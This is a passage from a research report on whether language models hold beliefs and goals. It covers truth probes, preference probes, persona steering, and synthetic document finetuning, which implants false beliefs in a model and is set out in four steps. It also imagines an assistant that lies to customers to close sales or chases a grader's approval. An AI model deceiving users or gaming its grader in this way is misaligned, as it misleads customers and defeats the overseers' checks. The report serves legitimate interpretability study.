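log-odds of "yes" = α + β × log-odds of z

The log-odds of a probability p is the logarithm of p/(1 − p). β must be positive, so a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. Together, α and β determine the threshold at which the model is equally likely to say yes or no. In this set-up, z functions as a belief and the threshold reflects the goal.

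For the most capable models, the hidden belief accounted for roughly 60 to 90% of the variation in answers that Smolin and Wilder had held back. When they fitted a shared version of the formula to two areas and tested it on the third, it still accounted for roughly 60 to 80%. The strongest model they examined in detail also acted on thresholds close to the stated ones. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision that was worded differently.

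These results don't show what goal a model pursues when nobody gives it one. The tests also involved one-off decisions about a single unknown, and the prompts gave the models no particular reason to mislead. Smolin and Wilder grant that a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that the models have beliefs.

They also measured how much a belief depends on the conversation. Two models reasoned about each of 30 cases per area five separate times and gave five probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in a model's answers to the same case came from differences in the reasoning it had written before answering. Anyone comparing an assistant before and after an update therefore needs many runs of each version. Otherwise, they could mistake a difference between two pieces of reasoning for an effect of training.

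### Three views of what a model has

On *interpretationism*, a system has beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, stress that on this view no particular internal state has to correspond to a belief, and the system doesn't have to be conscious. Interpretationists assign beliefs and desires together, since each explains behaviour only in combination with the other. If two assignments predict behaviour equally well, there may be nothing further to discover. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, who lean towards this view, give the example of someone who says they left a keycard at home. There may be no deeper fact about whether they believe it is on the bed, in a coat pocket or just somewhere in the bedroom. For an interpretationist, looking inside a model is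 mainly useful for predicting what it would do in situations that nobody has tried.

*Representationalists* think a belief requires an internal state with the right content and role. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), Goldstein and Levinstein test language models against five conditions that philosophers have placed on representation. A representation should carry information about the world, affect what the system does, support sensible reasoning, share the structure of what it represents, and result from selection, such as evolution or training. They argue language models meet all five. They are much less sure that models have beliefs and desires, because those states would also have to guide behaviour in a stable way, and a small change in wording can make a model behave very differently.

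Goldstein and Levinstein offer two possible answers to this worry. Each conversation might create a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires, or one stable aim, such as pleasing the user, might explain all the different outputs. If the shop's assistant aims to please, it may have started praising the blender to flatter customers who already like it, and its belief about the blender's reliability may never have changed. Goldstein and Levinstein leave the question open, but expect representationalists to find it easier to settle because researchers have complete access to a model's internals.

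Sceptics deny that language models have beliefs or goals. Lederman and Mahowald examine one such position, which they call *bibliotechnism*. It treats a language model as a cultural technology, like a library or a photocopier, that passes on what people have written. To the objection that models write new sentences, Lederman and Mahowald reply that a new sentence can inherit its meaning from the human text it is based on. They see new names as a harder problem, because a model can invent a name for something it has just made up, and no human text has used that name for that thing. An intention to refer to the thing would explain how the name refers to it, but a model that works like a photocopier would have no intentions.

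The developer would need to know whether a record of burnt-out motors will change the recommendation from the shop's assistant. This holds even if a sceptic is right that the update changed neither a belief nor a goal, only the assistant's tendency to produce certain text.

### A character's wants

A novelist knows what the villain wants without wanting it too. A language model needs similar knowledge, because people with goals wrote most of the text it learned to predict. *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) describes each document as the work of an author with beliefs, desires and intentions, and argues that the opening of a text narrows down what kind of author the model is continuing. The network may store "salespeople want to close the sale" as a fact about salespeople. When it writes as a salesperson, the same fact leads it to urge the customer to buy. Wanting to close the sale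 then looks like the character's goal, which the network represents as a belief about salespeople.

Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, ask what, if anything, has the mental states we attribute to a language model. They contrast an older picture with a newer one. In the older picture, the model is a simulator that can play countless short-lived characters, and neither the simulator nor its characters are good candidates for having a mind. In the newer one, later training makes one character, the helpful assistant, the default. A persona, in their sense, is a stable profile of behaviour that we can recognise across conversations and describe in terms of beliefs and values. They take seriously the idea that a mind belongs to a persona, either within one conversation or across all the conversations in which the model adopts it. An interpretationist can accept this idea if attributing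 beliefs and goals to the persona gives the best predictions. A representationalist will want to know whether the relevant states change with the persona, and early measurements suggest that representations of both truth and preference change with it.

Beckmann and Butlin ran a small experiment on the "Assistant Axis", a direction in activation space that separates the default assistant from characters such as ghosts and demons. They studied a conversation in which Qwen 3 32B gradually came to describe itself as conscious. Holding the model near the assistant end while it wrote its replies barely changed its position on the axis while it read the user's messages. They suggest that the model was using the axis to represent the user during those messages.

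They then altered the stored activations from the model's own earlier replies, which it uses as it writes, by about 15% along this axis. Asked "who are you?" ten times, the unaltered model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time, and the altered one called itself a "language model" every time. The results are preliminary and come from one model in one conversation, but they suggest that the same direction can describe somebody else and shape the model's own conduct at different times. If wants work the same way, a researcher can't classify a direction as belief or goal from its content alone, and has to check what it does when the model is speaking for itself.

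Some systems store desires as text. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, discuss agents in a simulated town, each combining a language model with a written memory. One agent's description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, and it invited every resident. On their account, the best candidate for its desire is a sentence of the form "You desire that...", stored in the same memory as its observations. The sentence counts as a desire because of how the program uses it to make plans. They argue that most major theories of belief and desire, including interpretationism, imply that such agents have both.

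An update to the shop's assistant could therefore change which character answers customers without changing what the network knows about salespeople. Under this report's working definitions, the assistant would have gained a goal even though the network had learned nothing new. Correcting the assistant's product information would not remove that goal, so the developer would have to restore the original character.

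### What the grader rewards

Suppose instead that the assistant wants its grader's approval, and the update teaches it that the grader rewards recommending the blender. The update has then given it a new belief and left its goal unchanged. An interpretationist would reach this conclusion by asking what the assistant would do if the grader's taste changed. If the assistant would behave the same way in every possible situation whether it wanted approval or sales, an interpretationist would have no reason to prefer either description. A representationalist would still distinguish the two by whether a representation of the grader contributes to the recommendation. A sceptic would point out that training makes high-scoring answers more likely whether or not the model represents a grader.

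An assistant that seeks approval also makes it hard to read goals from activations. A probe that separates the answers the assistant favours from those it rejects may be detecting the assistant's estimate of the score, which is a belief about the grader. The estimate and the preference match on every ordinary example. To separate them, a researcher has to change what the assistant believes about the grader, as Højmark and colleagues did with their contrasting beliefs.

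### A goal that follows from a fact

Now suppose the assistant wants the shop to do well and learns that the manufacturer pays the shop a bonus for every blender sold. It starts to push the blender. Chalmers's proposed log of attitudes would show something like this:

- Goal: the shop does well.
- Judgement (probability 0.9): each blender sold earns the shop a bonus.
- Goal: sell this blender.

Comparing the logs from before and after the update would correctly show a new belief and a new goal. To explain the change, the log would also need to record that the new goal depends on the new belief. Chalmers calls this extension *reason logging*.

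For an interpretationist, whether the goal depends on the belief about the bonus is a matter of what the assistant would do if the bonus ended. A representationalist can also ask how the network produces the goal. The network might work out each time that selling blenders helps the shop. Or training on many successful sales might have stored the aim of selling blenders separately, so that it no longer depends on the belief about the bonus. The two networks would behave alike for as long as the manufacturer paid. When the payments stopped, the first would stop promoting the blender, while the second would go on selling it. In the second network, an instrumental goal would have become something more like a terminal goal or a habit, and its earlier sales would not have shown the change. A sceptic would say that one network's tendency to sell blenders responds to news about the bonus and the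 other's doesn't.

### A changed moral judgement

Finally, suppose the update changes the assistant's answer to a moral question, and it now says it would be good to tell customers about a fault in the blender. This looks like a belief, since the assistant treats a statement as true. But we expect people who sincerely think they ought to do something to be somewhat inclined to do it. The philosopher David Hume denied that any belief has to come with a particular desire. If his opponents are right that a rational agent always wants what it believes to be good, then a change in this kind of belief is also a change in goals.

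David Lewis argued against one version of their view in papers from 1988 and 1996, which Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, explain and then try to get around. The *desire-as-belief thesis* states that for every proposition A there is another proposition, Å, which we can read as "A is good", such that a rational agent always desires A exactly as much as it believes Å:

V(A) = C(Å)

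Here V(A) is the agent's desire for A, on a scale from 0 to 1, and C(Å) is its probability for Å. Lewis asked what happens when the agent learns that A is true. V(A) is an average over the different ways A could be true, so learning A leaves it unchanged. But C(Å) becomes C(Å | A), the probability of Å given A. For the thesis to hold both before and after, C(Å | A) must equal C(Å), which means that whether A is good must be independent of whether A is true.

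Ordinary changes of opinion break this requirement. Let A be "the assistant discloses the fault". Some new evidence then moves a probability of 0.1 between the two cases in which it stays silent:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Discloses, and disclosure is good | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Discloses, and disclosure is not good | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Stays silent, and disclosure is good | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Stays silent, and disclosure is not good | 0.2 | 0.1 |
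| Belief that disclosure is good | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Desire for disclosure | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The belief is the sum of the first and third rows, so it rises. The desire depends only on the rows in which the assistant discloses, where the share that is good stays at 0.3 out of 0.5, so it doesn't change. The belief and the desire no longer match, even though the assistant has done nothing irrational.

Stefánsson and Bradley (2016), in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, object to the assumption that learning A leaves A's value unchanged, showing that it conflicts with the standard formulation of the decision theory that Lewis used. Their objection doesn't rescue the simplest form of the thesis, because they also refute every version with only two levels of goodness without using that assumption. Williams (2010), in *Counterfactual desire as belief*, considers replacing Lewis's decision theory with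 a causal one, which evaluates acts by what they bring about, and concludes that this is no easy way to rescue the thesis either.

Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, proposes instead that a rational person desires a thing to the degree of its expected goodness. This view is consistent with decision theory, and Broome thinks both Hume's followers and their opponents should accept it. If "good" counts as 1 and "not good" as 0, the expected goodness of disclosure in the table is 0.6 both before and after.

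Hájek and Pettit let the proposition Å change with the agent's state of mind. If "good" means something like "what I would approve of, as I am now", then its meaning shifts whenever the agent's attitudes do, and Lewis's argument no longer applies because it holds Å fixed. Lewis foresaw this reply and thought it too easy, since nothing would make the shifting proposition a claim about what is objectively good. Hájek and Pettit answer that several established ethical theories make "good" or "right" depend on the agent in this way.

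The argument so far concerns what rationality requires, and a real network might still use a single state both to judge that disclosure is good and to disclose. But the argument removes one reason to assume that the judgment and the behaviour must always change together, so a researcher has to test each of them. An interpretationist would check whether the assistant now mentions the fault when nobody has raised ethics. A representationalist would alter the state behind the moral verdict and see whether disclosure also changed. A sceptic would expect the assistant to have learned what a decent shop assistant says when asked, and the persona problem raises the same concern.

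### A distinction that experiments can test

Researchers can ask whether a state in a language model is *belief-like* or *goal-like* without deciding whether the model really believes or wants anything. The answer applies to a stated range of tasks and a stated persona. A state is belief-like if altering it changes the model's estimates and also changes its choices in ways that make sense given those estimates and its current aim. A state is goal-like if altering it changes which outcomes the model works towards while its estimates stay the same. Interpretationists, representationalists and sceptics can all accept the result of such a test, though they would describe it differently.

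For the four hard cases, the tests might look like this:

| Case | Test | The change is in a belief if | The change is in a goal if |
|---|---|---|---|
| A character's wants | Ask the assistant to describe salespeople, then let it serve a customer | Only its descriptions have changed | It pushes the sale itself |
| The grader's taste | Convince it that the grader now prefers a rival blender | It switches to the rival | It keeps promoting the first blender |
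| The manufacturer's bonus | Convince it that the bonus has ended | It loses interest in the blender | It keeps promoting the blender |
| The moral judgement | Let it sell the faulty blender without mentioning ethics | Only its moral verdicts have changed | It now discloses the fault |

Promoting the blender regardless of the news could also be a habit. To rule that out, the researcher can block the usual route, for example by forbidding the assistant to name the blender, and see whether it finds another way to make the sale. If the assistant promotes the blender half as often after the bonus ends, it has probably acquired both an instrumental goal and a tendency to promote the blender that no longer depends on the bonus.

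## Reading what a model takes to be true

A developer who suspects that the update changed the assistant's belief about the blender could ask the assistant, but an assistant whose goal is to make the sale might not answer honestly. Experimenters get honest probabilities from people by paying them for accurate forecasts. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) point out in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that this doesn't work on a language model, which can't receive the money and may not be motivated by it. Many researchers therefore look for beliefs inside the model, usually with a *truth probe*, a linear probe that separates true statements from false ones.

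### Building a truth probe

The labelled examples are plainly true or false statements, such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly". The researcher usually records the activation at the end of each statement, often from a layer near the middle of the network. The simplest way to fit the probe is to subtract the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones, the same method that produces steering directions. Suppose each activation had only two entries, with averages of (3, 1) for true statements and (1, 2) for false ones. The difference, (2, −1), is the truth direction, and setting b to −2.5 makes the score zero halfway between the averages. A new statement with the activation (2.5, 1) scores 5 − 1 − 2.5 = 1.5, so the probe classifies it as true.

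The other common method, logistic regression, adjusts w and b to fit the labels. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts* reports that Samuel Marks and colleagues found the simpler method generalized to new statements at least as well as logistic regression.

The researcher then tests the probe on topics it wasn't fitted on. A probe fitted on statements about cities should also work on statements about plants. The last step is a steering check. Marks and Tegmark asked a model whether statements such as "Paris is in France" were true while shifting its activations along the probe's direction. The shifts changed the model's answers, which is evidence that the model was using that direction.

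### What the probe may detect instead

In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell built probes that classified statements as true or false with high accuracy, but none of the statements contained negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40 and 60%, even after they also trained the probes on some other negated sentences. The probes may have learned how *likely* a piece of text is. "Paris" and "capital of France" often occur together, and adding "not" barely changes that.

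It is harder to rule out that a probe is tracking common opinion. Researchers need statements with settled answers, which most people accept, so a probe for "most people would agree" would score as well as a probe for truth. If the update included hundreds of enthusiastic reviews, the score for "this blender is reliable" might rise because the assistant now represents what customers think of the blender, regardless of whether it believes the blender is reliable.

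A probe can also pick up what the model is about to say. If the assistant is about to answer "true", its activations will partly encode that word, and the probe will give the developer no more information than the answer itself. An assistant that lied about the blender would then fool the probe as well. The steering check has the same weakness, because a push that makes the model say "True" more often may act on the word alone. (The overlap extends to goals, since a probe for a model's preferences can also separate true statements from false ones.)

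Herrmann and Levinstein suggest a better check. A researcher tells the model that it is raining and asks whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If the researcher pushes the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity and the model then recommends the newspaper, it was probably using that belief to choose.

### Four standards for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein set four standards that an internal state should meet, each to some degree, before researchers treat it as a belief.

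*Accuracy* means that the state is mostly correct on questions the model ought to be able to answer. True beliefs are supposed to help explain why the model performs well, so a state that was wrong about everything would explain little. We can't apply this standard to disputed questions, which are often the interesting ones.

*Coherence* means that the verdicts fit together. If the assistant gives "the blender is reliable" a probability of 0.9, it should give "the blender is not reliable" about 0.1, and a paraphrase should get the same answer. A researcher can test this without knowing the truth. Nobody knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but the probabilities of "even" and "odd" should still add up to 1. Coherence is too weak on its own, because verdicts that track what most Westerners believe can pass the same tests.

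*Uniformity* means that one way of reading the state works across subjects. There is some evidence against it. Marks and Tegmark found that the truth direction could differ even between positive and negative statements about cities. *The Shape of Beliefs* (Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues, 2026) found a related problem with degrees of belief. A small Llama model, given long lists of numbers drawn from a bell curve, learned to predict further numbers with about the right average and spread. Its activations for different averages lay along a curve, and a probe that separated two neighbouring averages became less accurate for more distant ones. Steering in a straight line from an average of 300 towards 500 made the predictions spread out too widely. If the assistant's confidence in the blender has a similar shape, steering along one direction could change more than that confidence.

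*Use* means that the model relies on the state as an agent relies on a belief. Testing this requires some idea of the model's goal. As Herrmann and Levinstein note, true beliefs help both a model whose goal is to inform people and one whose goal is to deceive them, but the two will use those beliefs quite differently, so the researcher needs tasks where the goal is fixed.

### Implanting a belief on purpose

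To test whether these methods detect a changed belief, researchers need a model whose belief they have changed themselves. *Synthetic document finetuning* (SDF) changes a belief by training the model on many generated documents written as if a chosen claim were true. Researchers also use SDF to see which goal a model pursues after its belief changes.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted claims such as the false one that professional bakers recommend baking cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. Their procedure has four steps:

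1. Write a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true, with supporting details and consequences.
2. Have a language model propose types of document, such as textbooks and news articles, then ideas for each type. The model writes the documents, criticises them and revises them.
3. Put a marker at the start of each document, which the model doesn't learn to predict, and mix in an equal number of ordinary web pages. Without these precautions, the trained model brings up the claim in answer to unrelated questions.
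4. Train the model to predict the text of 40,000 synthetic documents and 40,000 web pages.

The documents contain no examples of an assistant using the claim to help someone. If the model later sets a customer's oven to 450°F, it is acting on a claim it had only read.

### How deep an implanted belief goes

Slocum and colleagues tested 24 claims from four plausibility classes, implanting them one at a time in a Llama model with 70 billion parameters.

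| Class | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | 5 | An uprising against Syria's Assad regime failed in December 2024 |
| Event before the data ends | 5 | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down the LIV Golf tour in 2022 |
| Subtle technical falsehood | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane |
| Egregious falsehood | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

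They compared SDF with two other methods. For prompting, they had a model write 20 persuasive sets of instructions for each claim and kept the most effective one. For mechanistic editing, they used AlphaEdit, which finds a layer that stores a fact and changes the weights there, so that the model gives a new answer about a subject such as "the best temperature for baking cakes".

The tests of generality used tasks in which the claim mattered only indirectly. The model that had learned the cake claim had to write code for a smart oven, advise on safety in a commercial bakery and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Another language model judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the truth. Both prompting and SDF changed the answers, even when the task was several steps removed from the claim. For example, the false law of gravity affected estimates of the chance of finding planets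 around other stars. The effects of mechanistic editing mostly did not spread beyond the edited fact.

Slocum and colleagues told both prompted and SDF models that they had just been trained on something false, asked them to find the error in a passage that repeated the false claim, and had another model argue against the claim over four turns. Prompted models often gave the claim up. SDF models usually kept it and sometimes tried to persuade the opposing model, though they were more likely to give up egregious claims. One model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. In a separate test on Qwen3-32B, longer reasoning made almost no difference.

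SDF models became much less likely to assert the implanted claim when a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the truth. But a false account from the same search tool also swayed the original model, even though its training gave it good reason to reject that account. A developer who shows the assistant a record of burnt-out motors should therefore show the same record to the version from before the update. Otherwise, the developer could mistake a general readiness to accept documents for a weak belief about the blender.

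Slocum and colleagues made a comparison that bears directly on the difference between a belief and a goal. They instructed the original model to *pretend* that it believed a false claim, which it did convincingly on many of the tests. They then tested both models in situations where acting on the claim would cause real harm. For subtle claims and events before the end of the training data, the pretending model dropped the claim much more often than the SDF model did. The pretending model used the claim in order to follow instructions, and could drop it when following them conflicted with avoiding harm. The SDF model more often kept relying on the claim, as it would on something it took to be true.

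### What the probes found

Slocum and colleagues fitted a truth probe at layer 35 of the edited model, using 200 true and false answers to multiple-choice questions on topics such as companies, artists and plants. They then applied it to pairs of statements about each implanted claim. They counted the probe as detecting a changed belief only if it classified the implanted falsehood as true and the real fact as false. SDF produced this reversal at a high rate for most claims, but not for the most egregious ones.

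Prompting also raised the probe's readings, even though prompted models often gave up their claims when challenged. A high reading therefore doesn't establish that a belief will last. Repeating the measurement under pressure helps test this. When the prompt warned the model that it had been trained on something false, the readings fell further for prompted claims than for claims taught through synthetic document finetuning.

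Slocum and colleagues ran a stricter test of whether any single direction could separate implanted falsehoods from truths. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller Llama model and also used 20 facts they had left alone. They fitted a probe at layer 15 on 59 of these 60 topics, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each topic. The probe detected most of the implanted falsehoods, but missed every claim about events after the end of the training data and three of the five about earlier events. Egregious claims stayed distinguishable from genuine knowledge.

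A probe can distinguish an implanted falsehood from true statements even if the model believes it. Slocum and colleagues included implanted true facts so that the probe couldn't succeed merely by recognising claims from synthetic documents. When they left those facts out, the probe detected more of the falsehoods, so SDF does leave traces of the synthetic documents. They also used a sparse autoencoder to see which features the probe's direction resembled. Some features responded to false statements and some to hypothetical scenarios, but others responded to things being normal or conventional. The synthetic documents used words for surprise far more often than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have relied on that difference. This problem is similar to the earlier one with text likelihood.

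### One model for thousands of false facts

SDF normally requires a new training run for every claim. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, trained a single model to believe whatever appears in a special tag at the start of its prompt. They began each training document with a tag containing the fact the document was based on. They included true facts so that the model wouldn't learn to associate the tag with falsehood. They also included ordinary questions with an empty or irrelevant tag.

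They then put new false facts in the tag. When they wrote there that Bill Gates founded Apple in 1995, the model calculated the company's age from that date and wrote in its reasoning that it "remembered" the founding. Their *belief rate* is the share of answers that use the fact without mentioning the tag or the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the rate was 0.09 for the original Qwen3-8B, 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000.

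Beliefs from ordinary SDF still held up better when a user pushed back. The method also worked less well on a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, which acted on the tagged fact about 90% of the time but did so without citing the prompt in at most 20% of its answers. Sutradhar and Roger also tried reinforcement learning that rewarded the smaller model for using the fact without citing it. This raised the belief rate, but a model can learn to stop mentioning the tag without coming to believe its contents.

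### Looking for unspoken disbelief

Sutradhar and Roger therefore looked inside the model for signs that it still represented the fact as false. They used the *Jacobian lens*, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The lens converts an activation in the middle of the network into a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model output, either immediately or later.

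A *Jacobian* is a table of rates of change. Here it records how much each number in the final layer would move if a researcher nudged each number in an earlier layer. Gurnee and colleagues calculate this table at many positions in 1,000 texts and average the results. The average, J, captures what an activation usually leads to, and leaves out much of what is peculiar to one text. To read an activation x, they compute

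word probabilities = softmax(W · norm(J·x))

J·x converts the activation into the format of the final layer, and "norm" adjusts its scale. W, the model's own table, turns the final activation into a score for each possible next piece of text, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The older logit lens method leaves out J and so treats every layer as if it used the same format, which makes its readings of early layers hard to interpret.

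When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, the lens showed "halfway" and "done" in the middle layers, though neither word appeared in the prompt or the answer. In the last few layers, the lens showed the next word of the output instead. Researchers who want to know what a model takes to be true, and not just what it will output next, therefore read the middle layers.

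Sutradhar and Roger counted how many of the ten highest-ranked words meant something like "false", "wrong" or "mistaken", in English or Chinese. They took this count as the model finished the tag, before it saw any question, and averaged it over layers 16 to 28.

| Model | Fact in the tag | Average count |
|---|---|---|
| Original | False | 0.534 |
| Original | True | 0.007 |
| Ordinary SDF | The false fact it was trained on | 0.006 |
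| Ordinary SDF | A different false fact | 0.324 |
| Trained to believe the tag | False | 0.013 |
| Trained to believe the tag | True | 0.010 |

Sutradhar and Roger fitted a new lens to each trained model, in case training had changed the model's internal format too much for the old one to work, and got the same result. However, training had weakened the model's reaction to falsehoods more generally. For false statements in the prompt *without* the tag, the count fell from 1.74 in the original model to between 0.31 and 0.34 in the trained ones. Part of the drop may therefore have little to do with believing the particular fact.

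The lens can also miss disbelief. It covers only concepts that correspond to a single piece of text in the model's vocabulary, and Anthropic reports that recalling simple facts does not involve the part of the activations the lens reads. So a model could store Apple's correct founding date without any word for "false" appearing in the lens.

### Damage to the sense of what is real

Training a model on confident documents about things that never happened can affect more than its belief in the chosen claim. Peter Nutter and colleagues devised a test for this in 2026, which Sutradhar and Roger adopted. The test measures the probability a model gives to "real" when asked whether something is real or fictional. The *separation* is the average probability for real things minus the average for fictional ones, so a perfect score is 1.

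For invented names the model had never seen, such as the mineral "orrenite" and the "Ondari River", separation was 0.938 in the original model. It fell to an average of 0.620 across 25 models that had each learned one false fact through ordinary SDF, and to 0.842 in the model trained to believe the tag. Separation fell in the ordinary SDF models because they rated invented things as more likely to be real, with the average probability rising from 0.008 to 0.343, and not because they rated real things as less likely to be real. For famous fiction such as Hogwarts, separation in these models fell less, from 0.992 to 0.925.

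In *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts*, beliefs unrelated to the implanted ones stayed largely stable in a small Llama model. But a developer who probed only the implanted claim would miss that the model had also become worse at recognising made-up things, and might report only one changed belief.

### When nobody knows which belief changed

If the developer already suspects that the update changed the assistant's belief about the blender, the tools work fairly well. The developer can probe "this blender is reliable" along with its negation and paraphrases, include unrelated statements as controls, and check whether the assistant's warranty estimates have changed too. The claim is plausible and specific, much like the ones that SDF implanted most successfully. If the probe, the indirect tasks and the tests under pressure all indicate that the belief changed, the developer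 has strong evidence that it did, though the assistant's goal may have changed as well.

Finding a changed belief is much harder without knowing what to look for. A truth probe only scores the statements it is given, so someone has to choose which ones to try. If the developer writes 10,000 candidate statements and the probe's output flips by chance on 1% of them, a single real change would be hidden among about 100 false alarms. The stricter probe in the belief-depth study doesn't solve this, because fitting it required Slocum and colleagues to know which facts were false.

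The Jacobian lens doesn't need a candidate statement, but it shows only single words that the prompt brings up. Asking the model can work well. Slocum and colleagues found that SDF models often named the implanted claim when asked whether they held any surprising beliefs, but the training documents had presented those claims as surprising. An assistant trained on ordinary product reviews would have no reason to consider its opinion of a blender unusual. A test like Nutter and colleagues' could show the developer that the assistant had become more credulous, but the developer would still have to work out that the changed belief was about a blender.

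## Reading what a model prefers or aims at

The update may instead have given the assistant the aim of selling the blender, which a truth probe isn't designed to detect. Researchers have no labelled examples for training a probe to detect goals, but they can use the model's own choices as labels and look for an internal state that predicts them. They can also decode what the model believes about its situation and ask which goal would make its actions sensible.

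### Turning choices into utilities

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) drew up 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. A model may favour whichever option comes first, so they asked about each pair in both orders and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

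They then looked for numbers that would explain these results. Each outcome x gets an average utility, μ(x), and a spread, σ(x), which allows for inconsistent answers. The chance that the model picks x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²) )

The function Φ, which comes from the bell curve, turns any number into a probability. It gives 0.5 for zero and approaches 1 as the number grows. Suppose the shop's assistant gives writing a smoothie recipe an average utility of 1.0 and filling in a returns form 0.4, each with a spread of 0.6. Dividing the difference of 0.6 by the combined spread of about 0.85 gives 0.71, and Φ(0.71) is 0.76, so the assistant should pick the recipe about three times in four. A fitting program adjusts all the averages and spreads until the predicted chances match the recorded ones as closely as possible.

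The zero point and unit of the utilities are arbitrary, as in Savage's theorem. If an outcome's utility rises from 1 to 2 between two versions of the assistant, a developer can't conclude anything from that alone and has to check whether the outcome has moved relative to the others.

Such utilities fitted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which the model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Mazeika and colleagues could also predict the utilities from activations with a linear probe, and these predictions improved with model size.

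However, the utility a model assigns to an outcome can reflect its beliefs about what will follow as well as its goals. The larger models valued an uncertain outcome at roughly the average of its possible results, weighted by probability. This held even when they had to supply the probabilities themselves, as with "A Democrat wins the U.S. presidency in 2028", which could mean a win for any of several candidates. In 20 small scenarios, these models also valued a starting situation more when it was more likely to lead to a good ending.

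When the shop's assistant comes to believe the blender is reliable, its utility for "a customer buys the blender" rises from 4 to 6, while its utility for "a customer buys the blender and keeps it" stays at 10. If the developer measured only the first outcome, the change in belief would look like a change in preference. Describing outcomes more fully reduces how much the assistant's beliefs affect the measured utilities.

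### A direction that predicts choices

The models in that study mostly answered questions about hypothetical events, and their answers had no consequences. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) offered models two tasks at a time and had them choose which one to do. The 6,000 tasks came from five public datasets and included real user requests, competition mathematics and harmful requests. They calculated a utility for each task from the choices of two models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B.

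They then showed the model each task on its own, recorded the activation at the end of the request, and fitted a linear probe to predict the task's utility. They used 4,000 tasks to fit the probe, 1,000 to tune it and 1,000 to test it. On the test tasks, the probe's predictions correlated with the measured utilities at about 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen, where 1 would be perfect. When they left a whole topic out of the fitting and tested the probe on that topic, the correlations were still about 0.83 and 0.87.

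A probe could achieve this by detecting the type of task. If a model likes mathematics and dislikes paperwork, detecting mathematics is enough to predict many of its choices. Gilg and colleagues were looking for an *evaluative representation*, a state that encodes how favourable something is to the model rather than what the thing is like. As a control, they fitted a second probe to the output of a text encoder, a separate network that turns a passage into a list of numbers summarising its content. The encoder probe predicted the same utilities less well than the probes on the two models.

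They also changed the model's preferences without changing the tasks. Adding "you adore cheese" or "you hate cheese" to the prompt shifted both the model's choices and the probe's scores for tasks about cheese, with a correlation of about 0.95 between the two shifts. In another test, they changed one sentence of a ten-sentence biography so that the character either was fascinated by a subject or found it dull. Among 50 tasks, the one about that subject had the largest change in score in 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma and 26 of 28 on Qwen.

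Next, they tested whether the direction affects choices. On Gemma, they added the probe's list of weights, which they call the *preference vector*, to the activations for one task's text and subtracted it from those for the other. The chance that Gemma chose a task rose from about 1% with the strongest push against it to about 99% with the strongest push towards it. A random direction of the same size had no effect. They chose the range of strengths after seeing some of the results, so the exact endpoints deserve less weight than the size of the swing.

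The same method barely worked on Qwen. In a pilot with ten pairs of tasks, the largest swing was 0.06, compared with 0.94 on Gemma, even though the probe predicted Qwen's preferences better than Gemma's. Even Gemma doesn't depend on the direction. When Gilg and colleagues removed it from the activations, 98 to 99% of choices stayed the same, and removing a random direction changed more of them. Gemma must be able to choose using other information, so an update could alter its preferences without changing its activations much along this direction.

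### When the preferences reverse

An evil character should like what the helpful assistant dislikes. To test whether the preference vector reverses in this way, Gilg and colleagues paired 500 harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topics and supplied a reply that carried out each request. They read the probe at the end of each reply and subtracted the harmless score from the harmful one.

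| | Default assistant | Evil persona |
|---|---|---|
| Preference probe on Gemma | −4.52 | +1.15 |
| Probe on the text encoder | −3.23 | −1.01 |

Both probes scored the harmful exchanges lower with the default assistant. With the evil persona, the probe on Gemma scored them higher at the end of the reply. The encoder had the same conversation as input, including the description of the persona, so the words alone don't easily explain this reversal. This is good evidence that the direction represents some kind of evaluation. However, the reversed gap was only a quarter of the original size. On Gemma at the end of the request, and on Qwen at either point, the evil persona only narrowed the gap.

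Steering is evidence that the vector doesn't simply measure how closely the model obeys its persona prompt. Steering the evil persona towards a harmless task made it choose that task, although obeying the prompt would have meant choosing the harmful one.

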